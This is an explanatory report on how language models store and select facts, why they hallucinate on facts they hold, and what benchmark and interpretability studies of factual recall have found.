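# How fine-tuned language models select stored facts, and the hallucination that remains

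## What it means for a language model to store a fact and to select it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train it on billions of words or more, and in learning to predict them it also learns facts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a sentence beginning "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that predicts the next words well has, in some form, learned who wrote the book. The model stores such facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can produce from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt to copy from.

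The same models also state falsehoods fluently and without any sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucinations. Some occur because the model lacks the fact. But a model that answers one wording of a question incorrectly may answer another wording correctly, or may have answered correctly before its developers trained it further. In such cases, the weights hold the right fact, or once held it, but the model outputs a different answer. Selection is the process by which one stored association outscores its competitors and becomes the output.

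### From a prompt to a score for every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 textbook draft. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token position, called the hidden state, and each layer changes it by adding another vector to it.

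Two kinds of component add to the hidden states. The first is the attention layer, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the hidden state at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the hidden state at this and every earlier position. The more closely the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position. In the prompt "Milan is a city in", attention lets the hidden state at "in" draw on what the model has computed at "Milan".

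Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a kind of key-value memory, an interpretation from Geva and colleagues (2021). Each unit has a key, which is a pattern it responds to in the hidden state, and a value, which is a vector it adds in proportion to the strength of the match. This interpretation makes feed-forward layers an obvious place to look for stored facts, though it does not imply that any one fact is stored in a single place.

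After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a large matrix and obtains one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, or scores. Because every component has only ever added to the hidden state, the score for "Italy" is itself a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues write it out as one: a contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward layer, and one from the original token vector (leaving normalisation steps aside). One component can therefore raise the score of the right answer while another raises the score of a wrong one. A function called softmax then converts scores into probabilities:

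P(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b)),

where s(a) is the score of token a and the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. The model outputs either the most probable token or one that it draws at random according to the probabilities, appends that token to the text, and runs the whole computation again. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", the token "Charles" is likely, and once "Charles" is in the text "Darwin" is likelier still. The choice of the first token or two thus tends to commit the model to the rest of the answer.

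### Where the weights come from

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights so that it predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text. The model gets most of its factual knowledge from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on prompts paired with target answers, so that it responds to a question or an instruction instead of continuing the text. The training signal in SFT comes only from the answer, and it pushes the model towards that answer whether or not the model learned the fact in pretraining. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune that takes fewer computing resources. Developers freeze the original weight matrices and train a correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices with far fewer adjustable numbers.

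Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model generates responses, and training makes those that receive a high reward more probable. The reward comes from people's preferences between responses or, as in mathematics, from an automatic check. Each of these stages changes scores, including those of facts that don't appear in the new training data.

### One small contest of scores

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Milan is a city in" and only three continuations matter. The scores in this table are invented.

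| Candidate | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 6.0 | 71% | 6.0 | 37% |
| Greece | 5.0 | 26% | 6.5 | 61% |
| Spain | 3.0 | 4% | 3.0 | 2% |

At first the model answers "Italy" with a margin of 1.0, where the margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. Then something raises the score of "Greece" by 1.5, so the margin drops to −0.5 and the model answers "Greece". The answer is now false, even though the score of "Italy" is unchanged and whatever in the weights connects Milan with Italy contributes exactly as much as before.

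The extra 1.5 could come from the prompt, for instance from an earlier sentence about Athens, or equally from further training. Any part of a prompt that changes which stored fact the model selects is a cue, whether it is a keyword, a name or the layout of the request. The table also shows that a positive margin doesn't guarantee the more probable answer, because a model that samples from the first set of probabilities would still output "Greece" about a quarter of the time.

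### Four sources of factual error

The simplest cause of hallucination is that the model never stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. If the training text never mentioned this, or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn the association, the model has no correct answer to select and will guess based on what usually follows such questions.

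A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it in response to a particular request. Some models can say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, although both questions rest on the same fact. Calderon and colleagues therefore distinguish encoding from recall. A fact is encoded if it is present in the weights, which a model shows by producing it in at least one favourable context, such as the original passage cut off just before the answer. Recall means producing an encoded fact in response to a given request. It can depend on the request form (a statement to complete, a direct question or an entry in a list).

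In other cases the request does bring up the right fact, but a wrong answer scores higher. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, report errors that look like this. Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when the prompt opened with three worked examples, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when given a single example and an instruction to be factual and precise. Under a changed prompt, three models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24% of the questions they had answered correctly on all six attempts, depending on the model and the style of prompt. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes a similar problem in bracket matching, a task that doesn't involve recalling facts, and attributes the errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model.

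Whenever a model gives a wrong answer by taking its top token, a competitor has outscored the right answer. This happens both when the request fails to reach the stored fact and when it reaches the fact but a competitor still scores higher. The two cases differ in whether the stored association contributed anything to the right answer's score. Telling them apart in the Java Trench example requires measurements inside the model, because the text "Pacific Ocean" looks the same in both cases.

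The remaining source is damage from fine-tuning to a fact that the model used to produce. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, and found that the models began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This damage could mean that the association between Milan and Italy is gone, hard to reach, or intact but weaker than a competing one, as in the table above.

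A single accuracy figure does not show which of these sources caused the errors. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first lacks the other 30 facts, while the second stores all 100 but misses 30 because of how the questions are worded. Calderon and colleagues point to larger models or wider training data as remedies for failures of encoding, like the first model's, and to training after pretraining for failures of recall, like the second's. Comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning can also mislead, because a model that gains 15 new facts and loses 15 old ones shows no change. Kaplan and colleagues therefore separately score the new facts, the known facts they train on, and a set of known facts they keep out of training.

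*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. About 15% of them concluded that models need external knowledge, and most of that group (11% of the 91) did so without testing whether rephrasing the question or changing the instruction or decoding settings removes the error.

### What researchers count as a hallucination

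The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. In machine translation, it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended it to any generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. By that definition, a summary contains a hallucination if it adds a statement that is true but absent from the original article. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, keep conflict with the user's input as one category, add conflict with the model's own earlier text, and observe that most recent work concerns conflict with established facts. They also count unverifiable claims as hallucinations, but acknowledge that others would not.

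*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how far these usages differ. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that every evaluation has to specify the reference "world" against which it judges a claim.

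Claims from a model's parametric knowledge are judged against the real world, and a hallucination in the broad sense is a false factual claim that the model states as true. Kaplan and colleagues define it much more narrowly, as an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If a model answers a question about a city incorrectly both before and after fine-tuning, its errors count as hallucinations under the broad definition but not under theirs. What counts as residual hallucination, the error that remains after fine-tuning or after a remedy, also depends on the definition.

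Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a model that admits it does not know is not hallucinating. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if any rewording, instruction or decoding setting recovers the right answer, and a "confabulation" if nothing does. The first term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. When Kim and colleagues told two small models to give only an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Adding an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4%, and most of the rest became expressions of uncertainty. The added instruction thus removed nearly a third of the errors from the category of hallucination, which did not require the models to answer any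 more questions correctly.

The 62% is also a generous count of stored facts. For the typical question in that group, only about one rewording in six or seven produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not leak hints, but this check does not rule out lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. Simhi and colleagues used a far stricter standard, requiring six correct answers out of six. Because the two papers define a stored fact differently, their percentages do not measure the same thing.

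### What each kind of evidence can establish

Behavioral tests need only prompts and answers, so they work even on models whose weights are secret. A correct answer is evidence that a fact is accessible, but repeated failures don't prove that it is absent, because another wording might succeed. Interventions on a model's internals, such as replacing one hidden state with another mid-computation, can show what a component causes, at least for the prompts and open models that researchers try. Controlled training experiments compare runs that differ in one ingredient and can trace a lost fact to it, usually in small models and often with invented facts. Theoretical analyses derive which association must prevail under stated assumptions, and their conclusions apply to real models only as far as those assumptions hold. Trials of remedies show whether errors fall, but they are weaker evidence of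 why the errors arose. For example, when Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model kept its old facts almost intact but learned just 1% of the new ones.

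## Tests of released models: facts they store but fail to state

A tester has to ask a model for the same fact in several ways to tell whether the model lacks the fact or merely fails to produce it. Calderon and colleagues did this with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Developers very probably include Wikipedia in their pretraining data, so most models were trained on the sentences that state these facts.

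### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten tasks test whether a model encodes this. In one, the model must continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The other follows the same passage with a direct question, because a model trained to answer questions may not continue a text in the expected way. Four more tasks test recall without the passage. In two of them, the model must name the bassist, with one prompt in Wikipedia's wording and the other in a conversational style. In the other two, which reverse the direction, it must name the band Paterson formed. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these four.

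Calderon and colleagues put the questions to 13 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, collected eight answers to each, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out evasive and partly correct answers. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes either of the two passage tasks, and it knows a fact only if it passes all four of the open questions. The researchers tested encoding without "thinking", the working that a model writes out before its answer, and tested knowledge both with and without it.

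The combinations give five profiles. Encoding failures are facts that the model neither encodes nor knows, and recall failures are facts that it encodes but does not know even with thinking. Direct recall covers encoded facts that the model knows without thinking, and recall with thinking covers encoded facts that it knows only when it thinks. Inference without encoding covers facts that the model cannot supply from the passage but gets right when it thinks, perhaps by guessing or by combining other facts. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

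| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

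GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65% of the facts they encode but do not recall directly. It recovers at most 20% of the facts they do not encode, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model reach what it already stores.

Measured as the share of encoded facts a model can recall, access improves a great deal with size in the Gemma 3 models, though it still lags behind storage. Even with thinking, the smallest model fails to recall about 91% of the facts it encodes, while the largest fails to recall about 41%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that greater size improves storage but not necessarily access, since recall failures rise from 13% of facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. That conclusion is doubtful because a model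 that encodes more facts has more of them to fail on.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common when a question differs from what was common in the model's training data. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth, using page views as a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in training data. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Ten of the 13 models show the same pattern. The exceptions are the three smallest Gemma models, which often don't encode the rare facts at all.

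Recall also depends on the direction of the question. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Almost all the models tested in WikiProfile show a milder version of this. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% when the question runs in the same direction as the source text and 74% when it runs the other way. Thinking reduces this gap from about nine points to two. It also narrows the gap between popular and rare facts in Gemini 3 Pro, from 21 points to 12.5.

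In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions are no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they are easier. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. But when "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether it leads to Paterson, which requires only the forward association. Some wrong options can also be ruled out from the wording of the question. One of the wrong answers to the question about Paterson's band is "Friends Again", which appears in the question as the band the other members had left. The multiple-choice results show that the models store some connection between the two names, but they may store it in only one direction.

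### How much of the gap the scoring rules create

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four of the others. They reasoned that one success is enough to prove storage, while real knowledge should survive a change of question. But these rules would produce a gap between encoding and knowing even if every task were equally hard. If a model passed each task with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, it would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and knowing 0.9⁴ = 66%, figures not far from those of Gemini 3 Pro.

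The rules account for less than this calculation implies because the results are not independent: a model that passes one wording of a question will usually pass the other. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the passage tasks. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of the facts it encodes under the full rule, but only 17% on the two direct questions. Roughly half of its apparent recall failures therefore come from reversed questions, and the passage tasks never tested whether the model could produce those answers. The 17% is still substantial, and it is the better estimate of how often GPT-5 stores an answer but fails to give it when asked directly.

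The passages could also inflate the encoding figure by making answers easy to guess. They have a median length of 100 words and may name the place, the period and several of the people involved. Calderon and colleagues used a prompted model to discard facts that looked guessable, and they turned thinking off so that a model could not reason its way to the answer. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model passed either passage task for only 14% of facts, so the passages do not simply give the answers away. However, a larger model is better at guessing. Testing models on passages about events after their training data ends would have shown how much better, but the paper does not include this check.

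The checks it does include mostly concern scoring. The strongest models still encode nearly all the facts at a threshold of 0.99, and thinking recovers more than 10% of the facts at every threshold tested. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Direct questions remain easier than reversed ones both when the researchers include facts the models do not encode and when they compare only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

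Calderon and colleagues also ran 104 comparisons between Wikipedia-style and conversational wording and found no significant difference in any. These comparisons would not detect a change in wording that makes a model gain some facts and lose as many others. Experiments that control what a model learns do find strong effects of wording.

### Answers that a model ranks first but does not produce

WikiProfile infers storage from what a model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for it in the hidden states instead. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers: for each question they paired every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and computed

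K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer or for the word "True" when the prompt asks whether that answer is correct. For an internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is right. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than any external score.

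One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. There were two correct and four incorrect answers, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of the answer put the correct one higher in three pairs, ranking by the probability of "True" did so in five, and ranking by the probe did so in all eight.

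Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

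The average gap is stronger evidence than the 9%, because with a short list of candidates the right answer will sometimes come first by luck. A random ordering of the six Volvo answers would rank all eight pairs correctly one time in 15. A probe may also respond to features that often accompany correct answers, such as a name that appears in both the question and the answer. Calderon and colleagues interpret hidden knowledge differently, as facts that the right prompt could bring out. The two studies do not settle which interpretation is right, because *Inside-Out* worded each question only one way.

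Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the reference answer to the list, which nobody can do in practice.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

The facts in WikiProfile require no deduction, so it is not obvious why thinking helps models state them. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking increases the number of questions that models trained to think answer correctly nearly every time. They therefore rule out, as the main explanation for these models, that thinking just makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. The Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only prompted to work step by step, and the consistency of their correct answers fell. Training may therefore matter more than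 the extra text, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the same effect in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored facts are the same in both modes. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from each of two factual tests, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They drew 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, though there were few multi-step questions.

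To find out whether the content of the reasoning matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so length itself contributes, presumably because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

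The content of the reasoning also matters, most clearly over many attempts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, deleted any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. The names of the first nine kings were enough for the model to name the tenth, but filler of the same length was not. Across both tests, short lists like this recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. The researchers call this factual priming, in which the model generates what this report calls cues.

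Those cues can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model that could search the web to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The gap was much smaller when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A line fitted through the two success rates had a slope of about 0.85, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. Random error in the rates also flattens the line, so the true effect may be even smaller.

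Models may not make the best use of thinking by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and found that explicitly telling them to think step by step improved recall, although the same models need no such instruction in mathematics or coding. They also found that reinforcement learning on factual questions can teach models to recall more of the facts they store.

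### Confident errors on facts a model can state

Models also make errors about facts they recall easily. In the Java Trench example, Mistral-7B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the prompt changed. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) have since measured this class of error in more detail. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and again required six correct answers out of six. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of the questions and wrong all six times on about 30%, so very few fell in between.

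The researchers then took the questions that each model had always answered correctly and asked them again under new prompts. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and others were ordinary requests for help. Between 4 and 14% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Even when the prompt told the model to be accurate, 4 to 12% were wrong. Part of the effect may come from having fewer worked examples, since the original prompts contained three and the new ones only one.

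Simhi and colleagues used steering to check that the models held these facts. They computed the average difference between the hidden states behind correct and incorrect answers, and added it to the outputs of 48 attention heads while the model was answering. This difference contains no information about any particular question, so adding it should help mainly where the fact is already stored. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on facts classified as known, and 5 to 7% of the errors on questions the models had always answered incorrectly. The higher rate for known facts supports the classification, although steering left most of those errors uncorrected.

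Models make many of these errors with high confidence. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much repeated answers differ in meaning. They set the confidence threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9 to 43% of the errors on known facts counted as confident. The same confident errors also tended to recur under different prompts. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, two prompts shared on average 41% of their confident errors, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. A system that detects hallucinations by flagging unconfident answers will miss these errors.

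Confidence in wrong answers is higher after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow requests. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B with a prompt in the voice of a child with a school project. About 20% of the base version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

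This comparison comes closest among these studies to showing what fine-tuning does, but it does not isolate a cause, because developers change the training data, the objective and the expected prompt format together when they turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one. WikiProfile tests only finished models, so it cannot show which training stage caused an error. If GPT-5 can complete a passage about Oasis but cannot answer the question, pretraining may have stored the fact in a form that the model can recall only from the passage, or fine-tuning may have weakened an earlier ability to recall it from the question. Even if training after pretraining can fix such an error, it may not have caused it.

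### How often current models answer wrongly or decline

All of these models are now old. The newest in WikiProfile are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, and the work on hidden knowledge and confident errors used open models with at most 27 billion parameters. For models from late 2026, the available scores come from a simpler test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, published the first results that November. The best models scored barely above zero, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

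Scores have risen quickly since. Artificial Analysis later reported net scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original version of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or partially answered the other 9%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies about 12% wrong answers and 9% declined or partial ones.

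Developers seem to differ in how they balance answering against declining. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. The figures above imply a rate of somewhat more than half for Claude Fable 5.2. The rate is 4% for two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon. When they do not have the right answer, they almost always decline or answer partially, and they give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%, and a model of about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on the benchmark's earlier version. The scores also do not show how many of the declined questions concern facts that the model stores.

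## Tracing how a fact is recalled inside the model

To find out whether a request reaches a stored fact or a competing answer outscores it, researchers change part of the model's computation while it is answering and measure how the answers' scores change. They mostly use very short prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The prompt gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model must supply the attribute. Almost all of these experiments use prompts that the model already completes correctly, with an answer of a word or so, so researchers must largely infer where recall goes wrong from how it works when it succeeds.

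### Three steps from a subject to an answer

The best-known account of factual recall is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In this account, early layers add facts about the subject to its hidden state, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt, and attention then extracts the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state. The evidence comes from about 1,200 prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

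Only attention carries information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it between chosen positions, in a band of neighbouring layers, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

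By that point the subject's own hidden state has changed greatly. The researchers read it by applying the matrix that normally produces the final scores, which ranks tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's highest-ranked tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the end of a subject's name also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Removing the output of the early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%, while removing the output of the attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This build-up of related information is called enrichment. If the subject comes first in the prompt, enrichment cannot depend on the relation, so the model retrieves many facts about the subject, not just the one needed to complete the prompt. In 2024 Gottesman and Geva found that a probe on the same position can estimate how much information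 a model has stored about an entity before the model writes anything.

For 68% of the prompts, at least one of GPT-2's attention layers added a vector to the last position in which the eventual answer ranked above every other token. Feed-forward layers did this for 31%. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy the highest-ranked tokens from there. Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights link the subject to the answer in 30% of these extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. Some facts therefore seem to be stored partly in the attention layers.

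Reading hidden states as rankings of tokens is an approximation, and it works worst in early layers. The roles of feed-forward layers and attention also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-style models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention.

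### Many small additions to one score

In the three-step account, attention picks out the right attribute more or less in one go. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less precise process. They calculated how much each component adds to the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, they also calculated how much of that contribution comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts they wrote by hand, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

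Subject heads draw mainly on the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, regardless of which fact the prompt is about. One such head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from, and Chughtai and colleagues say that such a head misfires. Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both. The feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

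The table gives a worked example for the Colosseum prompt, using invented votes. A vote is the amount that a group of components adds to a score.

| Source of the vote | Italy | Rome | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Relation heads | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Mixed heads | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Total | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Rome", and the relation heads and feed-forward layers would each produce "Greece". The mixed heads would produce "Italy", but with a margin of only 0.6 and a probability of 51%. In the total, "Italy" has a margin of 2.2 and a probability of 84%, because it is the only candidate that is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country. The real model, Pythia, shows the same pattern, ranking Italy first, Albania second and Rome third.

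The same arithmetic can produce an error on a stored fact. Suppose the prompt names an obscure Italian monument. The subject heads add only 0.5 to "Italy" and nothing to "Greece", the mixed heads add 1.2 to both, and the other contributions stay the same. "Greece" now scores 4.7 and "Italy" 4.6. The model's stored association raises the right answer's score, but not by enough to overcome a general lean towards "Greece". Chughtai and colleagues found leanings of this sort in the relation heads and feed-forward layers, which raise some answers more than others, by much the same amounts for every subject. They did not test whether these leanings cause errors, because they kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens.

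Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%, leaving aside several components that lowered it. These shares depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. A head counts as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the score comes from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens, and as a relation head in the reverse case. The importance of each group also varies with the type of fact. When the researchers removed the relation heads' direct contributions to the score, the model's loss (a measure of how little probability it gives the right answer) rose by 710% for facts about which country a landmark is in, but by only 11% for facts about the main nutrient in a food.

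The heads' roles are less distinct in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head boosted the right sport while attending only to the words of the relation. Chughtai and colleagues traced this to earlier attention that had carried facts about the player to those words. When they blocked that attention, the head went back to boosting the same set of sports for every player.

The additive account also suggests why recall depends on the direction of a question, as it does in WikiProfile. Training on "A is B" strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that read B from it, but neither helps a model recall A from B. The researchers consider this indirect evidence because they did not train any models.

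Two later papers support parts of the account. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers can recall facts using one relation head and one subject head. The proof constructs the weights for a simplified task, so it shows that this division of labour can work but leaves open whether training produces it. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation inside Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using natural sentences with blanks. A probe trained on five examples of each of five relations identified the right relation about 90% of the time from the separate outputs of attention heads. Accuracy was only about 65% when the probe could use only what the heads had drawn from the end of the subject. This fits the idea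 that the relation reaches the last position largely from other words, although a probe may detect information that the model does not use.

### Several paths to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how many layers a model needs to recall a given fact. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts per model, each with a single-token answer. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model correctly completes with "German".

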